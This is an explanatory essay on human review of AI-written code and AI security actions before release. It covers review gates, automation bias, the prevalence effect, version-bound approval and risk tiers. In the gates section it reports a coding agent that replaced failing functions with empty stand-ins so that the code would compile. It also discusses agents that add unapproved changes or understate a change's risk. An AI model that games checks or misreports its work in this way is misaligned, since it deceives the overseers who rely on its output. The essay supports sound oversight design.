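# Human review of AI-written software and AI security actions before release

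## What human review before release is

In human-in-the-loop review, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. Organisations use it mainly in software development, where AI systems now write much of the code, and in computer security, where AI systems read warnings of possible attacks and propose responses. An *output* here is whatever the AI system submits for approval, such as a set of code changes, a verdict on a warning, or a command it would run next.

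Suppose an online shop wants its password-reset links to stop working after an hour. An engineer types that request into a *coding agent*, an AI system that plans, edits files and runs commands to finish a software task. The agent edits three files, adds two tests and opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the main code. The change passes all the *automated checks*, which are tests, scanners and other programs that run on a change without human judgement. A second engineer reads the changed lines and clicks "approve". Minutes later the change is in *production*, the live system that customers depend on. The automated checks and the second engineer's approval were both *gates*, points in the path to production that an output cannot pass without a stated check or approval.

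Suppose the change has a flaw. Links that the shop sent earlier have no expiry time, and the new code treats a missing time as "still valid", so the old links keep working indefinitely. Neither of the agent's tests covers an old link. The flaw is a *silent defect*, an error that passes every automated check shown to the reviewer. The second engineer is the last person who can catch it before it goes live.

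The security case starts in a *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its detection software raises far more alerts than there are attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. *Alert triage* means deciding whether an alert or a reported email is a real threat. At the first stage, an analyst either closes the alert or passes it up for deeper analysis.

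Suppose that on payday a laptop in the accounts department triggers an alert by running a script that fetches a program from an unfamiliar address. An AI system pulls the laptop's logs, judges that it is probably infected and proposes to isolate it by cutting every network connection except the one the security team needs to examine it. An analyst then sees an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or deny one action. Allowing the isolation stops the script from spreading to other machines if it was malware, but if it was the IT department's own update tool, an accountant loses access to payroll.

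### Three places for the person

Organisations do not always ask for approval first, partly because some actions are more urgent than others. The shop can wait until tomorrow for its new links, but malware can spread while a security action awaits approval. Organisations can instead let the AI system act at once while a person watches and can intervene, which is often called human-on-the-loop. For example, the system isolates the laptop from the network at 2:10 a.m., and the analyst on duty reconnects it if the evidence looks weak. They can also let the system run and have someone audit it afterwards, for instance by reading a sample of last week's isolations.

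Live supervision suits actions that are harmful to delay and easy to reverse, but it works only if someone notices the error in time. An audit comes too late to help the accountant, though it may spare the next one. Of these arrangements, only prior approval can keep an error from having any effect, but it also delays every sound output. The discussion here focuses on prior approval and covers supervision and audit where they support it.

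Large organisations use both human approval and automatic action. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), an announcement from the company's cloud conference, describes engineers approving AI-generated code. It also describes agents in Google's security operations centre that automatically triage tens of thousands of threat reports a month. Even where human review is available, it doesn't always happen. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review, according to Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14 percent, about the same as for code written by people. Programmers seem to have become more cautious again, although Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends can reverse when the data are counted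 in different, equally defensible ways.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

The practice of requiring a second person is older than AI-written code. In security, the two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for certain acts, such as handling a nuclear weapon. The rule protects mainly against one person's malice or recklessness. Software review grew out of concern about honest mistakes and the cost of fixing them late.

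Michael Fagan, an engineer and manager at IBM, developed the formal version of human review. He had started in hardware, where an error in the finished silicon meant scrapping the part. Fagan (2001) recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* that teams of engineers who examined hardware designs after exhaustive testing still found many defects that the tests had missed. When he moved to software in 1971, people often signed off specifications because the deadline had arrived, and rarely with a clear understanding of what was in them. Approving something without examining it is usually called *rubber-stamping*, and it was evidently common decades before AI wrote software.

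*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the inspection, a meeting with fixed roles. A team of about four people took part: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. Everyone studied the material beforehand. In the meeting, one member, usually the coder, explained the logic branch by branch, at about 150 lines an hour for systems code. The team wrote errors down but did not stop to solve them. Sessions lasted two hours at most because error detection tended to decline after that. The moderator then checked that every recorded problem had been dealt with. If more than five percent of the material had been reworked, the team inspected all of it again.

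The early results were good. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 82 percent of the errors known after six months of use. But this was one small program written by two programmers, and the percentage leaves out errors that nobody had noticed yet, as do nearly all figures of this kind.

Few teams work like that now. In modern code review, one or two colleagues read a pull request at their own desks and leave comments in a web tool. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) repeats Bacchelli and Bird's standard 2013 definition of modern code review as informal, tool-based and regular.

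Although this lighter version is popular, it is unclear how many defects it catches. *Attitudes, Beliefs, and Development Data Concerning Agile Software Development Practices* (2019) repeats a figure that peer reviews catch around 60 percent of defects. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. Both could be true if reviewers mostly catch superficial defects, as one company's experience suggests. *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017) reports that after four months of mandatory review, a detailed checklist was turning up obvious bugs, typos and formatting mistakes, which were not the kinds of defect the team had expected. The shop's old reset links would be a deep error of logic, because nothing on the changed lines looks wrong and the reviewer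 has to remember that other links exist.

### What review was for besides finding defects

Teams kept reviewing anyway, partly because review has other benefits. At the company with the checklist, it spread knowledge between people on separate projects and stopped anyone from secretly adding a low-quality "Band-Aid" fix. Agarwal and colleagues also list governance and the training of newcomers. Fagan's inspections cross-trained people quickly, and authors who attended them learned to avoid the errors they had watched their colleagues find.

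Fagan maintained that inspections should aim only to find defects, because experiments had shown that detection became significantly worse when a team added even one other objective. Fagan invented the inspection method and gives no numbers for this claim, so it deserves some caution. Still, an ordinary pull-request review combines the search for errors with teaching, arguments about style and record-keeping, which may make the search less effective.

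Accountability is the other long-standing purpose of review. A reviewed change has a named author and a named approver, who can both explain their reasoning later. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues for ending mandatory human review, except for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

### What AI changes

The most visible change is the volume of AI-generated code. Google said in April 2026 that 75 percent of its new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50 percent the previous autumn and 25 percent in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the percentage a relevant measure, and the company now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito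 por IA já não faz*, 2026).

The total amount of code matters more to a reviewer than the share written by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Monperrus cites an older figure that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. At the same reading pace, eight times the code would take 80 to 120 percent of their working hours. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different companies, and Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. But it shows why people cannot keep reading code as they did before, and why Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude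 writes it.

AI also weakens a clue that reviewers used to rely on. When a person writes code, sloppy names and missing comments often go with sloppy thinking, so experienced reviewers slow down when they see them. A language model produces tidy names and helpful comments whether or not the logic is right. CodeRabbit's *You’re addicted to AI code generation. Now what?* (2026) argues that reviewers challenge messy code but tend to approve clean-looking code quickly. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it has an interest in this claim. Monperrus makes much the same argument but offers no new experiment. The effect is still plausible, and it applies equally to a well-phrased explanation of why a laptop is infected. It also adds to automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less because it usually works.

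Unlike a human author, a coding agent cannot lose its job or be taken to court. Engineers in Fagan's meetings could learn from a colleague's comment, but a model that starts its next task afresh does not learn in quite the same way. CodeRabbit compares blaming the AI for a failure to blaming a compiler, which describes how the failure happened but absolves nobody. Responsibility therefore falls on the people around the agent, though it is not obvious which of them. The engineer who typed the request for the reset-link change, for example, could be seen as its author or as its first reviewer.

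Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests had no reviewer other than the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agent-written code therefore gets less independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer. Counting the developer as the author is safer, because whoever wrote the request is likely to share its oversights. *Independent review* here therefore means review by someone who neither wrote the change nor instructed the AI that wrote it.

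Monperrus concludes from the volume and fluency of agent-written code that having people review it is a dead end, because the queue grows, reviewers approve whatever looks correct, and the assurance is illusory. Monperrus would instead have independent agents review the code and call in a person only for high-risk changes or when an agent reports uncertainty. The point about the queue is hard to dispute. Whether the assurance is illusory depends on how often reviewers catch errors, which an organisation can count.

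### The four results of a review

A reviewer approves or rejects, and the output is either sound or faulty, which leaves four possible results.

| | The output is sound | The output contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | Correct approval: an infected laptop goes offline | Missed error: the shop's old reset links stay valid |
| Reviewer rejects | False alarm: an infected laptop stays on the network | Correct rejection: the reset-link change goes back for repair |

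In a SOC, "false alarm" usually means an alert about harmless activity, but in the table it means the reviewer's mistake of refusing a sound output. If the AI proposes isolating a laptop that really is infected and the analyst refuses, the refusal is a false alarm, and the attack continues. If the AI wrongly proposes closing an alert and the analyst agrees, the result is a missed error. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review.

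The *detection rate* is the share of faulty items that a reviewer catches, calculated as correct rejections divided by the sum of correct rejections and missed errors. It can be very different from the share of decisions that were right. Suppose that 20 changes in 1,000 contain an error, a *prevalence* of 2 percent. A reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 98 percent of the time but has a detection rate of zero. A second reviewer who catches 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 50 sound changes is right 94.5 percent of the time and has a detection rate of 75 percent. Most teams would prefer the second reviewer, provided they can tolerate the 50 delays.

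The approval log doesn't show whether a reviewer reliably catches errors, because it records the same name and time whether the approval was correct or the reviewer missed an error. The difference becomes visible only when a missed error surfaces in production as an *escaped defect*.

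## Why careful people miss AI errors

A competent, conscientious reviewer can still miss many errors. Psychologists studied why this happens long before AI wrote much code, mostly in pilots, industrial plant operators, and people who search X-ray images for tumours or weapons. They found several causes, which often act together. A reviewer who has stopped looking needs different help from one who looks hard but lacks the knowledge to recognise the flaw, so it helps to know which causes are involved.

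### Less checking of a system that usually works

Suppose the engineer reviewing the shop's reset-link change has already approved forty of the agent's pull requests this month, found nothing wrong, and has their own code to finish by Friday. Reading the forty-first pull request line by line seems like a poor use of the morning, so the engineer skims it, which is an example of automation complacency.

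In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Most code reviewers have other work waiting, so they review under these conditions.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that operators in industrial control rooms will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log was a classic way to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can likewise click a compulsory "approve" button without noticing what they are approving.

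Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. That limit applies better to an analyst supervising live isolations overnight than to someone reading a pull request. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those studies watched for brief signals, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the viewer chooses to move on. A pull request stays on the screen too, so a reviewer who misses a flaw in one usually had the chance to look longer.

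### Wrong advice and missing warnings

People show automation bias when they follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. This can lead to errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer believes a false claim in the agent's summary that all reset links now expire after an hour. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the reviewer never thinks about old links because no automated check flagged them.

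Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured errors of commission among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did it again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates shown. The AI improved their performance overall, but at a rate of about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Some of those switches may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without the AI. Time pressure, applied to half the images, did not make the switches more frequent but made the resulting errors larger.

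The experiment also shows how strongly advice can pull on a judgement. Researchers often measure the pull as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Moving halfway towards a well-meant, independent second opinion is generally reasonable, though people usually move less, about 30 percent of the way on average. But a code reviewer who is half persuaded by the agent's summary still has to either approve or reject the change.

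Warning people about automation bias does not seem to prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention.

### Losing the skill and the picture

Bainbridge's larger argument is that automation can make operators less skilled over time. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the equipment and taking over when it fails. Because skills deteriorate without use, an experienced operator may become inexperienced after a long spell of monitoring, yet still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

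Knowledge fades with disuse, as manual skill does. Bainbridge argued that people recall what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An engineer who last built a login system years ago may not think of the old links in the database. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Much the same could be true of software now. Many engineers who review AI-written code learned to spot errors by writing code and watching it fail, and their successors may get less of that practice.

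Operators also lost their ongoing awareness of what the plant was doing, now called *situation awareness*. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must decide on minimal information. A reviewer who opens an agent's pull request is in a similar position. A colleague who wrote the code would at least have understood it and could answer questions, but when an agent wrote it, possibly nobody on the team understands it.

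Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible" in one respect, because operators must check the decisions of a computer that was installed to decide better than they do. This argument applies better to security than to code review. An AI system might compare a laptop's behaviour with that of a thousand others in seconds, and the analyst can only judge whether the verdict looks acceptable. Code review is hard but not impossible, because a reviewer can often test a result with much less work than it took to produce.

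*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and from experience of industrial plants, so it cannot show how quickly a programmer's skills fade. Its conclusion about training is still worth taking seriously. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

### The rarer the error, the larger the share missed

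People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, whether or not a machine is advising them. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* or low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the proportion of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets missed rose about fourfold, as Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

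Radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single test session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because a test session differs from a clinic in other ways, such as having no patient waiting for the result.

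Haste explains part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people respond more quickly when targets are rare, and that many misses are slips in which the searcher saw the target but had already answered "absent". Searchers caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. Chen and Howe report that a chance to correct did not help in harder searches, which suggests that slips don't explain every miss and that an "undo" button would not be enough.

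People also appear to miss rare kinds of targets more often than common ones. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. This is discouraging for code review, where a particular error, such as treating a missing expiry time as valid, might turn up once in several thousand changes even if 2 percent of an agent's changes contain an error of some kind.

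Visual search is only an analogy for reading code, though. Screeners look for something visible in the picture, such as a gun in a suitcase, and often spend only about six seconds looking, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). A code reviewer may have to think of something that isn't on the screen, such as the shop's old reset links, but can also run the program, ask a question or come back tomorrow. The fourfold rise in misses may therefore not apply to code review. Some increase is plausible, because anyone who expects to find nothing is likely to stop early, but direct evidence such as the experiment on silent defects in code should count for more.

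### Less able or less willing to reject

A reviewer may start missing more errors because they have become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or because they can still tell them apart as well as before but need more evidence to reject one. *Signal detection theory*, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between these two explanations.

Suppose every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks fine. The theory usually treats each group as a bell curve, with both curves equally wide. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The *criterion*, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts rejecting, measured from the midpoint between the curves. The formulas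 are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

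These invented figures describe one reviewer on three occasions. In March the reviewer works with an experimental agent that gets half its changes wrong. By September the agent has improved and rarely makes errors, and the reviewer has grown lenient. In December the reviewer is exhausted. The last two columns apply each month's rates to the same 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound changes rejected, of 980 |
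|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 17 | 157 |
| September, lenient | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 10 | 23 |
| December, exhausted | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 157 |

Between March and September, the share of errors missed rises from 16 to 50 percent, but d′ stays at 2. Shown one faulty and one sound change side by side, the reviewer would pick out the faulty one as often as before. The reviewer has only become less willing to reject changes. In December, the reviewer catches the same share of errors as in September but wrongly rejects far more sound changes, and so has become worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones.

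Chen and Howe report that in the real experiments, rarity consistently shifts the criterion towards answering "absent". Some studies find that rarity also lowers sensitivity (d′), while others find no change. The literature calls the shifted criterion "conservative", which is confusing here because a conservative reviewer approves more.

### What 2,784 people did with AI suggestions

Much of this research predates current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a more recent randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. According to the report, people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The experiment's own paper, *Bias in the Loop* by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reports less clear-cut results.

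Online workers each checked ten greenhouse-gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI-extracted but had prepared them themselves, to control which were wrong. Workers marked each figure correct or incorrect. One randomly chosen group also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

That extra step made workers reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for workers without the extra step, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference in accuracy. The step seems to have changed workers' criterion for rejecting a figure more than their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones. The result is still a warning for any team in which approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation. That arrangement favours approval, and in security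 a missed error may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The finding about attitudes is weaker. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the participants, and they could not assign people to like or dislike AI. The sceptics caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so being suspicious improved a participant's chance of being right. In a queue where 2 percent of changes are faulty, the same suspicion would produce far more false alarms for each error caught.

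Workers whose first three figures were all correct checked the rest about as well as workers whose first three were all wrong. This counts against the idea that people become complacent after a few good results, though three figures is a very short track record. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no meaningful difference.

The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Most had no training in emissions accounting, and being more suspicious would not have taught them the rules. Because no group did the task without suggestions, the experiment also cannot show how many of these misses were due to the AI label rather than the difficulty of the task.

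### Experts doing their own work

Online workers paid a small fixed sum have little reason to care whether a company's emissions figure is right. Professional reviewers usually have more at stake, and some evidence suggests that this helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people using AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias, and the four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own field. When experts doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker. The strongest evidence of bias came mostly from online workers or from experts doing tasks unrelated to their jobs.

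Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to check. This is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The survey covers few studies, and its breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. The studies also differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict uncertain outcomes, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and people may rely on AI more when a question is that hard.

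The survey does not fit easily with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are also susceptible to the bias. Perhaps expertise reduces it without removing it. The pathologists' results suggest this, because those with more professional experience relied less on the AI, but the group still abandoned some correct answers. Expertise is less reassuring when errors are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also subject to the prevalence effect.

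For software and security teams, the encouraging results should apply best to people who know the system and will have to deal with the consequences, such as an engineer who maintains the shop's login code. An equally senior engineer from the payments team who quickly clears the change from a shared queue may be more like the online workers.

### When less checking is reasonable

Checking a reliable system less is often sensible. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* similarly argues that searching less hard for rare targets is probably adaptive in most of life, but may not be in cancer screening. Trust becomes complacency when reviewers check too little given the chance of an error and the harm it would do.

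As a rough calculation, suppose 2 percent of an agent's changes are faulty, both in the shop's help pages and in its password-reset code, and a careful reading takes half an hour and catches 75 percent of the faults. If a missed fault in the help pages takes ten hours to put right, careful reading saves an average of 0.02 × 0.75 × 10 = 0.15 hours per change, or nine minutes. That is less than the half hour the reading takes, so skimming is reasonable. If a missed fault in the password-reset code takes 200 hours to put right, careful reading saves an average of three hours per change, and a reviewer who skims is being complacent.

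Reviewers estimate an agent's reliability partly from the errors they notice. The lenient reviewer in September caught ten of the twenty errors in 1,000 changes, so the agent appeared to be wrong 1 percent of the time. If the reviewer then checks even less and catches only five errors in the next thousand changes, the agent will seem twice as reliable, although its error rate has not changed. The reviewer's trust will keep growing until the missed errors are discovered some other way, such as when customers report that their old links still work.

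## Arranging the review steps from draft to release

A reviewer who is the only safeguard has to look for every kind of error, from a typing mistake to a missing rule about old reset links. An organisation can reduce that work by placing several checks between the draft and production. Programs and written agreements then handle the errors they are suited to, which leaves the reviewer more time for the rest.

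### Five gates in order

The first gate is agreement on the specification, before the agent writes any code. The person who wants the change writes down what it must do and how to check that it does, and a second person agrees. For the shop's reset links, the specification might read, "No link works more than an hour after we send it, including links we sent before the release." The engineer's original request didn't mention links sent before the release, and adding them lets a test check for the silent defect.

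Agreeing on the specification catches misunderstandings and forgotten cases while they are still easy to fix. It cannot catch coding mistakes, or a case that neither person thought of. It also leaves a dated document that reviewers can later compare with the code. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. By that standard, a help page may need one sentence of specification and a payment system several pages.

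Some evidence suggests that agreeing on a task's goal and limits early helps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of AI agents, and found that the typical error entered 18 percent of the way through. A task contract, which fixes the goal and limits at the start, was among the controls that would have applied to most of the failures. But only 13 of the 95 errors began during task setup, so a contract would often have helped by giving a later check something to compare the work with. In most of the runs, the agents were answering research questions rather than producing software.

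Automated checks come next, and they run again on every new version. They catch code that doesn't build, features that have stopped working, and known insecure patterns such as a password left in a file. They miss whatever nobody wrote a check for. The shop's agent wrote both the code and its tests. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* recommends defining the checks before the code exists, because an agent that writes both only moves the problem from the code to the tests.

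An agent may also pass a check without doing the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. When asked to make the code compile, Claude at first replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Before merging, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running. The record from this gate should therefore list which checks ran on which version, which did not run, and the results.

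Human review is the third gate. A person can notice that the code meets a wrong specification, or that a change conflicts with another part of the system. Osmani (2026) suggests in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that every pull request give the reviewer four things: its purpose in a sentence or two, proof that it works, its level of risk with a note of which parts AI wrote, and one or two places that need human attention. The last item is useful, but it could narrow the review too much, because a reviewer who goes straight to the suggested places may never think about old links. The record should include the reviewer's name, the version, and what the reviewer examined.

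Reading code shows little about how it behaves when thousands of people use it at once. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a survey in which technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own engineers' code at review, yet saw more failures once it ran. Its weak spots included handling unusual inputs and simultaneous operations. New Relic, which ran the survey, sells software for monitoring live systems, and its figures rest on what leaders reported. Still, it is plausible that reviewers miss problems that appear only when the code is in use.

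Release approval is a separate decision from accepting the code. The approver considers whether this is a good time to release the change, whether it will clash with other changes due the same day, who will monitor it, and whether anyone has tried undoing it. This catches sound changes that would go out at a bad time, such as an hour before the shop's biggest sale. It rarely catches flaws in the code, because the approver seldom reads the code. The record lists who released which version, where and when. With Bun, Sumner merged the translation when he was confident enough to commit to it but not yet to release it.

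The last gate is a *staged release*, which puts a change live for a small share of users or machines first, with a way to undo it. It catches crashes, slow pages and sudden rises in failed logins. The record includes the measurements from each stage and any decision to stop the release or undo the change.

Staged release often misses rare faults. If a fault affects one login in 10,000 and the first stage covers 1,000 logins, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 logins. Staged release is even more likely to miss faults that the system records as successes, such as letting a customer reset a password with a link from last year.

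Restoring the old code does not recall a sent email or return a stolen account. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In the others, the fault often lay in a plan that the restored agent would repeat.

### Why approval belongs to one exact version

Suppose the second engineer approves the reset-link change at 11:00. At 11:20 the agent finds a failing test and adds three lines to fix it. If the approval still counts, the shop will release those lines without anyone having approved them. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm and is only finishing its task.

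The remedy is to tie the approval to an identifier for the exact version. Most teams already have one, because the version-control program Git gives each version a *hash*, a short code computed from its content. Changing even a comma produces a different hash. The approval record stores the hash, and the release system compares it with the hash of the version it is about to release. If the two differ, the release stops and the change goes back to the reviewer.

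This rule is part of SLSA (2025), a published standard that sets security levels for producing software and added requirements for writing and reviewing source code in version 1.2. At the highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to each change on a protected branch, a line of code that the organisation guards. Their approval covers the final revision, so anything added during the review needs review too.

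Approval also applies only to the setting it was given for. Under SLSA, moving fully reviewed code to a different branch generally requires another review, except for well-understood automatic steps such as preparing a release. The same code can have different effects in different places. For example, a script that deletes old customer records is harmless on a test system with invented customers but could do damage on a live one.

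The software that runs can also differ from the version that was scanned or approved. According to SLSA, accidents, insiders and stolen accounts can change software at any step between the source code and the finished package. A thorough approval record therefore also identifies the settings and outside components that the change depends on.

A reviewer who reopens an approval doesn't always have to reread the whole change. They can start with the difference between the approved version and the new one, then consider whether the new lines alter the meaning of the rest. It also helps to stop the agent from adding to a change while someone is reading it. Otherwise, a reviewer may have to approve the same change five times in an afternoon, and is unlikely to read it carefully the fifth time.

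The same principle applies to security actions. An analyst who lets an AI system isolate one laptop has approved only that action on that machine, given the evidence at the time. The system needs a new approval if it later proposes isolating the laptop next to it, or isolating the first one again after the IT department has explained the script.

### Sorting outputs into risk tiers

Few organisations can run the full sequence of checks on every output. A *risk tier* is a group of outputs that receive the same checks because errors in them would be about equally serious. Four questions, each scored from zero to two points, are enough for a first sorting into tiers.

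| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to one person or machine | Annoyance | Lost time or a small cost | Lost money, data or security |
| Reversibility | Minutes, with no loss | Hours, or with some loss | Impossible, or lasting harm remains |
| Reach | One person or machine | One team or a few customers | Most customers or a shared system |
| Ease of checking | A glance or a complete test settles it | Tests cover the main cases | Correctness depends on rare cases or outside knowledge |

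A total of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 is medium and 6 to 8 is high. Because the points are simply added, a permanent, serious harm to a single customer might score only 4 and be rated medium. Any output that scores 2 on both harm and reversibility should therefore go in the high tier whatever its total. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and a team should move them if serious mistakes start to appear in its low tier.

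Three changes at the shop show how the scoring works.

| | Harm | Reversibility | Reach | Ease of checking | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Low |
| Expiry of reset links | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | High |
| Moving delivery addresses in the database | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |

In the text change, the agent rewrites a help page to tell customers that reset links last an hour. If the page is wrong, some customers will try a dead link and ask for another, and the shop can restore the old wording in minutes. A one-sentence request and an automated check for broken links are enough before release, and someone can read a sample of such changes later. Other text changes would score far higher, such as new wording on a page about allergens or a new sentence in the coding agent's instructions about what it may do.

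**The login change** scores 2 for reversibility because the shop can put the old reset code back within minutes but cannot undo a break-in that happened in the meantime. Before anyone merges code that touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, Osmani's rule requires a person to consider how an attacker might abuse it and a security tool to scan it. The specification should mention links already in customers' inboxes, and a test should try one with no expiry time. For the staged release, the engineers can add a counter for resets that use links more than an hour old, which should stay at zero. Without the counter, the first stage would show only that people can still reset their passwords.

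A database migration changes how a live system stores its data. Here the agent proposes to copy delivery addresses from the order records into a new table and then delete the originals. If the copying script keeps only each customer's latest address, the shop loses the record of where it sent earlier parcels. Restoring last night's backup would bring the addresses back but lose today's orders.

A change to a database that all customers share is hard to release to only 1 percent of them, so the shop makes the change in stages. First it rehearses the migration on a copy of the live data. Next it creates the new table and fills it without altering the original records, then compares the two for a few weeks. It deletes the originals in a separate change that needs its own approval. Until then, the shop can back out of the migration by continuing to use the original records.

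Size does not affect the score, since the reset-link flaw may be a single line. A pull request that mixes a wording change with a login change belongs in the tier of its riskiest part, which is a good reason to split it. An agent should not be able to lower its own tier by describing its work as a small tidy-up, because the files it changes are better evidence of the risk.

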